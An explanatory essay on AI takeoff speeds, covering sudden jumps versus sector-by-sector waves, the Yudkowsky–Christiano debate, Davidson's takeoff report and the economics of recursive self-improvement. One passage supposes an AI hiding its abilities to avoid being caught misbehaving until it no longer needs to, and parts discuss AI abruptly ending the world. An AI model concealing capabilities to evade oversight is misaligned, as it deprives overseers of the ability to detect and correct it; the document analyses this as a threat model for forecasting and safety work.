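# AI takeoff: one sudden jump or a series of waves across sectors, and how to measure which is underway

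## What an AI takeoff is, and how a jump differs from a series of waves

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects to transforming research and the economy, or, as the research group AI Impacts describes it, from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff is different from AI timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives. Two people can agree on that date and still disagree about whether the world then changes in a week or over forty years.

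The traditional picture of takeoff is a single abrupt jump. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) traces this picture to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued that one system could improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself further, and soon outstrip the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson replied that no single project was likely to get so far ahead of the rest, although he too thought AI could make the economy double within months. Since then, it has become common to picture takeoff as a series of separate accelerations, with software and mathematics speeding up early and laboratory science and physical industry later.

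Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists some reasons the difference matters for anyone who has to prepare. A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, so one company or state is more likely to end up far ahead. If sectors change in turn rather than together, a government can watch what happens to programmers before the same thing happens to chemists.

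People arguing about AI takeoff often conflate three questions: how fast it is, whether it breaks from the previous trend, and whether sectors change at the same time or one after another. Knowing the answer to one tells you very little about the others.

### Speed and breaks from trend

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. This scale is too coarse for much of the current debate, because a takeoff of eight months and one of eight years both count as moderate.

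A discontinuity is a jump well above the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures its size by how many years early the progress appeared. If an index has risen by 10 points a year and one new system adds 100 points, that is ten years of progress at once. Ten to a hundred years counts as a moderate discontinuity, and a hundred or more as a large one.

A jump is measured against the previous rate of progress, so a steep trend can bring enormous change without any discontinuity. If a quantity already doubles every year, ten years of progress multiplies it by about a thousand (2 to the power of 10), and any smaller increase is less than a moderate jump. Choosing the trend also takes judgement. Barnett notes that technology moved much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so extending the eighteenth-century trend would have underestimated later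 progress.

The online discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes an example of a takeoff that is both fast and continuous. It assumes that AI can perfectly substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output grows by 3% a year, while AI output triples every year. Four years before AI output catches up with human output, it is barely 1% of the total. Total output then grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% over the next four years, and doubles in the fifth. People living through this would probably call it an explosion, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

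A slow takeoff could also include sudden breakthroughs with long quiet stretches between them. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed and continuity as separate axes and describes continuity as a measure of surprise.

The term "slow takeoff" can be misleading. Many writers use it for a world in which weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist, and AI may have large effects sooner in that world than in a "fast" takeoff. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

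### What AI can do and what it changes

A capability takeoff is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, and an impact takeoff is a rapid rise in their effects on the world. Davidson thinks a fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but he also shows how either can be fast while the other is slow.

If regulation and safety concerns keep very capable AI systems out of the economy, and those obstacles ease only over decades, a fast takeoff in capability produces a slow takeoff in impact. In a written debate with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, Yudkowsky remarked that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An AI that cut the design time to an hour would therefore barely change how soon a vaccine became available.

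Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, told Axios for *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) that a jump in what a model can do does not instantly automate the task, because companies still have to build a lot of software around it. Axios says coding gained early because the work already had the structure AI needs. If that is right, two sectors could receive the same model on the same day and see its effects years apart.

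Impact can also rise more abruptly than capability. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a view in which AI takes over AI research and improves steeply but smoothly, becoming vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, hardly improves during those months. Then, within months or even days, the new AI produces technologies that would have taken people centuries to develop.

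Cotra suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk comes from this gap. Many people who are not especially worried now expect that within a few years there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work a person can. But they expect it to take a very long time to change the physical world.

### Two operational definitions

Christiano proposed a test for impact in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles in any single year. Otherwise, it is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% recently. Christiano added that in a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling (9% a year) should also come before a two-year doubling (41% a year). Barnett adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which world output never doubles in a single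 year.

The takeoff in the economy where AI output triples every year counts as slow under Christiano's test, because total output grows about 2.2 times in the four years before its first one-year doubling. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would grow by only about two-thirds over the corresponding four years, and the takeoff would count as fast. The boundary is therefore somewhere above threefold AI growth a year, so many takeoffs that count as slow would not feel slow to anyone.

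Davidson turns the test into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical series he uses, every doubling since 1913 has had a ratio below 2. He also reports a simpler measure, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. In the tripling economy that takes about two years, which is hard to reconcile with calling the takeoff slow.

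In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. If he is right, any test based on output will produce a result too late to be useful.

Davidson's main measure therefore concerns capability. It counts the years between the first AI that could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the first that could readily take over all of them. The details carry a good deal of the meaning:

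- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. For a plumber it includes taking in the sights and sounds of the problem and choosing a plan.
- Each task has a weight equal to what people earned while doing it in 2020, so 20% means a fifth of the pay and not a fifth of some list.
- "Readily" means that it would pay organisations to adapt their work so that AI could do the task, and that they could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority.
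- To automate a task fully, there must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

Because the measure concerns what AI *could* do, a ban on using AI in hospitals would leave it unchanged. For the same reason, nobody can simply look the figure up. Davidson says that most of his capability measures are not straightforward to observe, at least today.

Christiano's test adds up the output of the whole world, and Davidson's measure pools every kind of cognitive work, so neither shows when each sector moved.

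### How a total can hide waves

A sector wave is a marked acceleration in one field or industry at a different time from accelerations in others. There are decent reasons to expect such differences in timing. Davidson thinks takeoff speed will plausibly differ between domains, depending on how far regulation or scarce physical equipment holds AI back in each. Barnett reports a related argument from the researcher Tobias Baumann that AI will probably surpass people in some domains and not in others, so it is misleading to talk of a single moment of "human-level" AI.

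An example with ten equal-sized sectors shows how spreading their automation over time affects the total. Each sector goes from 10% to 90% automated in two years along the usual S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, then quick, then slow again. If t is the number of years since a sector's midpoint, its automated share is 1 / (1 + 9^(−t)), or 10% a year before the midpoint, 50% at the midpoint and 90% a year after it.

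If all ten sectors share a midpoint, the total follows the same curve and rises by an average of 40 points a year over those two years. If the midpoints are instead spaced two years apart, each sector reaches 90% just as the next reaches 10%.

| Years after the first sector's midpoint | First sector | Second sector | Third sector | All ten, moving in turn | All ten, moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
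| −1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 17 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

When the sectors move in turn, the total rises by about 5 percentage points a year. It takes sixteen years to go from 10% to 90%, while each sector takes two. The total's yearly rise varies between about 4 and 6 points, which would be easy to mistake for noise in real data. An economist who saw only the total would report steady adoption and no takeoff, even though ten workforces in succession went through an upheaval just as abrupt as when all the sectors move together.

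Someone inside the first sector can make the opposite mistake. They see automation there go from 10% to 90% in two years and may conclude that the whole economy is taking off, even though that sector's wave raised the economy-wide total by only 8 points.

The example also suggests that a jump and a series of waves are two ends of a scale. With midpoints one year apart, the total rises by about 10 points a year through the middle of the period, compared with about 20 when they are six months apart. A takeoff's place on the scale depends on the gap between waves relative to the length of a single wave, which can be measured only with figures for separate sectors. Real economies are more complicated, because sectors differ in size and one that lags can hold back the output of the others.

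### Uplift, time horizon and another meaning of "wave"

Uplift is how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. If a job takes a programmer three hours without AI and two hours with it, the uplift is 1.5.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

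*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, uses "wave" in a different sense, which also depends on task length. The study plots AI's success rate against how long tasks take people. If the curve falls steeply, a modest improvement in the AI moves tasks of a certain length from almost certain failure to almost certain success, which the group calls a crashing wave. If the curve is fairly flat, success rates rise gradually on short and long tasks together, which the group calls a rising tide. In text-based work, they mostly found a rising tide.

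Their crashing wave is narrower than a sector wave, because it describes how abruptly AI masters a narrow set of tasks, while a sector wave describes when an industry speeds up relative to others. A field could see a rising tide, with AI improving on five-minute and five-hour tasks alike, and still have its sector wave three years after software.

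## The argument over a sudden jump

The case for a sudden jump begins with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. He also thought human survival depended on building it early.

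The argument does not settle how long each round of improvement takes, or how much machines just short of Good's threshold will already have changed the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have debated both questions, but mostly the second.

### Yudkowsky's case

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from Good's paragraph and asks how fast a mind's intelligence grows when the mind uses it to improve itself. Scott Alexander recounts one passage in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post about the later debate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected transistor density to keep doubling at the same pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine minds running a million times faster than human ones, which would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds and the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's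 death in about 21 hours. He asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. The old growth rate depended on how much thought people were putting into the problem, and these minds could put in far more.

That is an argument for speed. Yudkowsky's argument for a break from trend relies on thresholds, and his favourite comparison is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out. If it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. Although the two reactors are almost identical, if both start with a thousand neutrons, then after ten thousand generations the first has practically none and the second has about 22 million.

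Yudkowsky's main evidence that minds have such thresholds is the step from chimpanzees to humans. He estimates that chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he infers that some small changes make a mind competent in many new fields at once, and that AI developers could run into a change like that too.

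This is why he expects ordinary growth until a decisive event. His main scenario, as of 2021, was that the economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds. He thinks that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but that an AI that could build its own molecular machinery could break from that trend permanently.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano starts from the common observation that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, someone will build the worse version first, and if that version is nearly as useful, it will have had large effects before the better one exists. Six months before anyone could raise the money for an AI that could take over the world, half that money would have been enough to build a less capable AI that would still transform the world,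 and somebody would probably have built it.

He expects AI that can make the economy grow by about 50% a year to come before AI that can make it grow by 100%, probably years earlier. His test, whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, is a stricter version of the same claim. If he is right, the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

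The argument that large effects must come early depends on an almost-finished AI being useful and on many people competing to build it.

Christiano considers chimpanzees the best argument against his view, but still a weak one, because evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology. Large and easy gains in those abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems, so they would look for such gains. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to create a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would have hired them sooner.

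### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued directly in September 2021, after Yudkowsky had gone through Christiano's 2018 essay section by section. Discussing the comparison with chimps, Yudkowsky accepted that people trying to build general AI should expect a different curve from evolution's. But he thought Christiano had gone from "this case is different" to "this case will be smooth" without showing why. He said chimps cannot build nuclear plants because their abilities do not generalise, and that a fairly small change fixed this in humans.

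Alexander scaled the 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years between chimps and humans equivalent to about one year. That would be too short for a four-year doubling of output, even with plenty of intermediate steps. Alexander calls this comparison very forced and thinks the chimp example deserves little weight. That seems right. The example shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, but one case from blind evolution is weak evidence of how often this happens when thousands of engineers are looking for such changes.

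They also disagreed about precursors in general. Yudkowsky argued that a precursor can contain most of a technology yet have hardly any of its impact. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year before it and handled 10% as many transactions. AlphaFold, the first protein-structure system from the AI company DeepMind, did not start to replace other ways of determining protein structures, but AlphaFold 2 did.

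Christiano replied that such jumps had happened where too few people were competing. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, broke the trend because a large laboratory had moved into an area where individual programmers had set the records. Even then, he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected developers of the most powerful AI to compete with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, which would leave few easy gains of that size.

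Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right projects. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that people could know but few do know. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with everyone working on machines for travel, but few others were working seriously on their problem. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive prototype came from a project outside the main effort. Christiano did not claim this was impossible, and said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

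Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. At some point, people and AI together would make AI progress twice as fast as people alone. The pace might double again after six months, then again after three. This would still be runaway growth, but AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and he saw no reason for that to wait until AI could double its own capability in ten seconds.

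Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't behave this way near a threshold. He granted that the mediocre self-improver might come first, but perhaps by only a month or an hour.

Alexander found the chain-reaction comparison confusing because neutrons disappear and improvements to an AI do not, but his own thought experiment suggests a way to repair it. He imagines Elon Musk replacing his brain with a computer he can reprogram, then needing a year to find a breakthrough that makes him slightly cleverer. The second breakthrough might come sooner, because Musk is cleverer, or later, because he has already found the easiest one. If the difficulty of breakthroughs grows faster than Musk's intelligence, progress slows down; otherwise it speeds up.

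So there could be a threshold, but crossing it would not necessarily cause a jump. Just past it, Musk's second breakthrough would take only slightly less than a year. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump requires a long stretch in which better AI hardly helps with AI research, followed by a point at which AI can do all of that research. He sees no particular evidence for this, and neither the chimp example nor the chain reaction provides any.

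Christiano described one way a hard takeoff could happen. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and later changed their minds, the delayed progress could arrive very quickly.

### Why a smooth trend might not be visible

Several of Yudkowsky's arguments would still apply if Christiano were right about the technology. One is about regulation, where the dispute is more about governments than about AI. Yudkowsky thinks self-driving cars might still not be on general sale when AI ends the world, because manufacturers need permission to sell cars, while a hostile AI would act without permission. Similarly, flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade or migration. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and data centres.

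Another reason to expect a sudden jump is that an AI might hide its abilities. If it expected people to catch it misbehaving, it would have a reason to hide them and wait. Its abilities could grow steadily while their visible effects stayed small, and the effects could then increase suddenly once it no longer needed to hide.

The argument also depends on which measure is plotted. In an online discussion quoted in Alexander's article, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT language models had mostly continued an existing trend in Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nothing on such a graph shows where a model stops being a toy and becomes useful. Alexander gives a simplified example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200, which also takes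 one year, transforms society.

Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point at a smooth line like this and then promise smooth effects on the world. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict the effects too, including the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it, and that Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. This is a reasonable demand to make of someone who claims that events keep proving him right. But Yudkowsky could still be right about the danger even if he can't name a good measure in advance.

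### What each predicts before the end

The two spent much of the conversation looking for something to bet on, with little success.

| Before a decisive event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Very likely grows by 10% in some year | Probably stays on trend, but 10% growth is possible |
| Value of AI products | Rises steadily in many industries | Could stagnate or leap |
| Investment in AI | Reaches trillions of dollars | Grows that much only if AI finds huge profits that regulators cannot block |
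| AI's progress on a given task | Often moves slowly through the human range | Jumps would be unsurprising |
| The decisive system | A plain example of technology already earning trillions | May be an odd prototype from the edge of the field |

World output and investment offer the clearest tests of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. On other questions, Yudkowsky's view is mostly compatible with both what Christiano predicts and the opposite. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved so much in two that programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano expected steady improvement. Ten years of gradual improvement in coding would be evidence for Christiano's view, but not very strong evidence against Yudkowsky's.

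Christiano and Yudkowsky also agreed in not expecting a company to come out of nowhere with an AI that earned a fortune. Christiano doesn't expect it because he expects steady progress, and Yudkowsky partly because he expects regulation to get in the way. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that their two worlds look the same until you are dead, and this agreement removes one obvious way to tell them apart.

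Three months later they did find a bet. Yudkowsky gave AI a somewhat better chance than Christiano did of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favored Yudkowsky. But fast progress in mathematics is compatible with either view, and Alexander could not quite see how the bet connected to takeoff.

Both sides were less certain than the argument can make them sound. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about one in three. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that he was right about the doublings fell about 4% after the debate, to 69%.

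### Jumps in other technologies

If technologies often jump, Christiano's starting assumption is weaker than it looks. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, including ship size and the time needed to cross the Atlantic. It found ten robust jumps that each equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate.

That count depends on having enough early data and on choosing the right kind of trend. Chess programs' ratings have risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, while ships have grown by a roughly constant percentage. If you fit a straight line to something that grows by a roughly constant percentage each year, ordinary growth will eventually look like a jump.

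AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain a jump, so its count of ten events in 38 trends, or 26%, is weak evidence of how often technologies in general jump. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without selecting them in this way and arrived at 24%.

Many of the jumps also had limited practical importance. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris in the First World War, could fire a projectile more than 40 kilometres high, six times the previous height record for a man-made object, but it was not much of a military success. A huge advance is easier to make on one feature than on everything that makes a weapon, or an AI system, useful. AlexNet, an image-recognition system that people often cite as a break in AI progress, was not on the list.

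The Atlantic crossing is better evidence for Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could cross the ocean without stopping until 1919. By then they were much faster than the fastest ships, so the record crossing time fell abruptly. If the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had had the range, it would hardly have beaten a ship. Steady gains in speed caused a jump because aeroplanes lacked the range to use them on this route until 1919. AI could cause a similar jump if it became excellent at most parts of research before it could finish a project on its own.

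People disagree about how much of this carries over to AI. Rob Bensinger argued that physics doesn't depend on what people find impressive, so predicting the first nuclear weapon meant studying chain reactions, not telescopes and steam engines. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which gave people a specific reason to expect a jump, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. He added that researchers had been working on AI for about sixty years and might already have found the easy gains, and that a jump near human level is a narrower prediction than a jump at some point in the technology's history. He thought the starting estimate should be well below 24%, perhaps as low as 5%.

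A later defence of the sudden jump, *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, concedes that extremely profitable technologies rarely have a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. Its counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but they are weaker evidence about AI because far more people are trying to improve it.

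The historical record is a decent reason to think a jump is less likely than not, but not to dismiss the possibility, since even Shah's low estimate is one in twenty. Christiano's estimate of one in three is not directly comparable, because world output could fail his test without a sudden jump in any technology.

### Davidson's gradual but fast takeoff

Tom Davidson's forecast in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* falls between the two positions. He expected continuous progress, but thought the takeoff could easily be over in a few years. He gave about a 10% chance that AI would go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks to readily doing all of them in under three months, 25% in under one year, 50% in under three years and 80% in under ten.

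In another article on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that the model behind the report ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. How long takeoff lasts depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks rather than 20% of them, and on how quickly developers can supply it. Davidson thought the gap could be anything from tenfold to a billionfold, with values around ten-thousandfold the most likely. The supply grows faster as investors spend more once AI looks exciting and as AI does more of the research.

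To cross a ten-thousandfold gap in three years, effective compute must grow about 22-fold a year. In the median scenario, effective compute is already growing about tenfold a year well before the takeoff, so a three-year takeoff needs only moderate acceleration. Davidson expected AI to become significantly superhuman 1 to 12 months after it could do all cognitive tasks.

Yudkowsky's concern is that someone might invent a new kind of AI that works much better than today's and makes the estimates of compute irrelevant. The model mostly assumes this won't happen, so its median of three years applies only if there is no such invention, and is not evidence that one is unlikely.

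Davidson held these views in January 2023, and one of the model's assumptions soon became outdated. The model set a "wake-up" date of around 2034, when investors would realise how important AI was and spend far more on it. Alexander already thought this was much too late when he wrote about the report.

### The dispute in late 2026

By October 2026, indices of AI capability had risen a long way without a large jump, as Christiano expected, while world output was still growing at an ordinary rate, as Yudkowsky expected. Both camps can therefore find support in the record so far.

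One reader who reviewed part of the 2021 exchange thought Christiano's predictions looked slightly better than Yudkowsky's, because Christiano had predicted more investment and revenue before AGI and smoother progress in coding. But Christiano had wrongly expected the chipmaker Nvidia to fall behind other companies that benefit from AI. The reader found Yudkowsky harder to grade because he had mostly avoided confident predictions.

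Yudkowsky has conceded, however, that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a "village idiot" to seeming like Einstein. In 2008 he had used a chart that placed the two very close together on the scale of possible minds, and many people took it to mean that AI would pass from one to the other almost at once. The concession favours Christiano, who expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast AI will move beyond that range.

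The economic half of Christiano's prediction looks worse. In one online discussion, a participant who was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been still offered to bet, at two to one, that world output would not double over four years before it doubled in one. The participant argued that AI systems are improving much faster than the economic value they produce is growing, and that automated AI research will widen the gap. On this view, smooth progress before then is only weak evidence against a sudden jump, because people who predicted one expected it only once AI could do AI research and improve itself.

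Another participant replied that AI is already doing some AI research, and found it hard to believe that things would suddenly explode when AI went from doing 99.99% of someone's work to 100%. This repeats Christiano's argument about mediocre self-improvers, and it is a good reply to anyone who expects a jump at the moment of full automation. But his prediction about output could still fail, because AI research could speed up smoothly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy carried on as usual.

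Ordinary growth doesn't show that Yudkowsky is right about a jump either. World output would look much the same now whether AI were still decades from transforming the economy or a four-year doubling were about to begin. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also took part in these debates, thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, in which case output is the wrong thing to watch.

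Christiano's prediction is hardest to reconcile with the belief that extremely powerful AI is only a few years away. For world output to double in the four years to the end of 2030, growth would have to average about 19% a year from the end of 2026. Someone who expects AI to double the economy every year from 2031, without a period of roughly 19% growth first, is predicting what Christiano would call a fast takeoff, even if AI capabilities improve smoothly.

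## When AI that improves AI research would feed on itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI does research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. As in the thought experiment about Elon Musk's brain, this leads to an intelligence explosion only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into improving it so far. The returns to research, r, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. If both start at 1, then

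S = R^r

If a fixed number of people do the research, R grows by the same amount every year. Each doubling of R then takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows down whatever the value of r.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so they do twice as much research per year. But R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for S to double, so each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Since that research is done twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(−(r−1)/r), times as long as the one before.

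If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 78% more research than the last one, but AI works twice as fast, so it takes about 11% less time. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs 138% more research, so even at twice the speed it takes about 19% more time. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

Small differences in r make a large difference over many doublings. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.2, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient (ten doublings) in a little over three years, and the tenth doubling takes two months. If r is 0.8, the same gain takes more than twelve years, and the tenth doubling takes more than two years.

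*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. At an r of 1.01, each doubling would take only 0.7% less time than the last.

The formula assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do an essential part of it, doubling S doesn't double the research effort. The formula also assumes that the stock of chips is fixed, which excludes any help from new hardware, and that AI researchers have enough computing power for their experiments. It assumes that r stays the same too, although researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first and software efficiency must have some upper limit.

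A loop with r below 1 could still matter. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that handing research over to AI would speed up progress at first, even if progress later slowed.

### What past research suggests about r

Nobody has seen AI do all of AI research, so estimates of r come from research by people. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that software efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year and research staff 2.36-fold. Dividing the logarithm of 2.51 by the logarithm of 2.36 gives an r of 1.07.

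Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each central estimate.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
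| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. Chess and computer vision may also be poor guides to language models. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software improvement that range from threefold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples every year, r is 1 at the low estimate and 2.1 at the high one.

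### Whether a shortage of computing power would block the loop

AI researchers also have to run experiments, such as training small models to see what works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other preliminary work, and 10% for final training runs. If AI took over all the thinking while the number of chips stayed the same, a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the pace of research.

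How much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, or how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. If research needs them in fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. If the elasticity is high, better researchers could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Tadepalli reports that estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution.

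Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to have their full effect. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model, have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to use it. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, AI would stop improving no matter how good its algorithms became.

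People who expect an explosion usually reply that a shortage of chips would slow AI researchers down without stopping them. Scott Alexander gives a version of this reply in remarks on *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, and Alexander expects such gains to compound. But the researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had worked in, and a modest initial gain doesn't show that more will follow.

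The historical estimates of r can't settle the dispute, because the supply of AI chips has also been growing, recently by about 3.3-fold a year. Some of the progress that Tadepalli credits to extra staff may have come from extra chips. If so, r would be lower with the chip supply held fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

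### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption of full automation and ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.

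They take r to be about 1, so the next doubling will come as quickly as the last only if research effort also doubles. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points of capability roughly double the research done, which means each point adds about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for AI progress to feed on itself, switching to it would have to make the company's research 15% more productive. The real gain is probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have needed roughly an elevenfold speed-up.

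Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that it seems to be strengthening. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which suggests the current feedback is even weaker.

However, this conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. There is also some evidence that r is lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort is achieving less.

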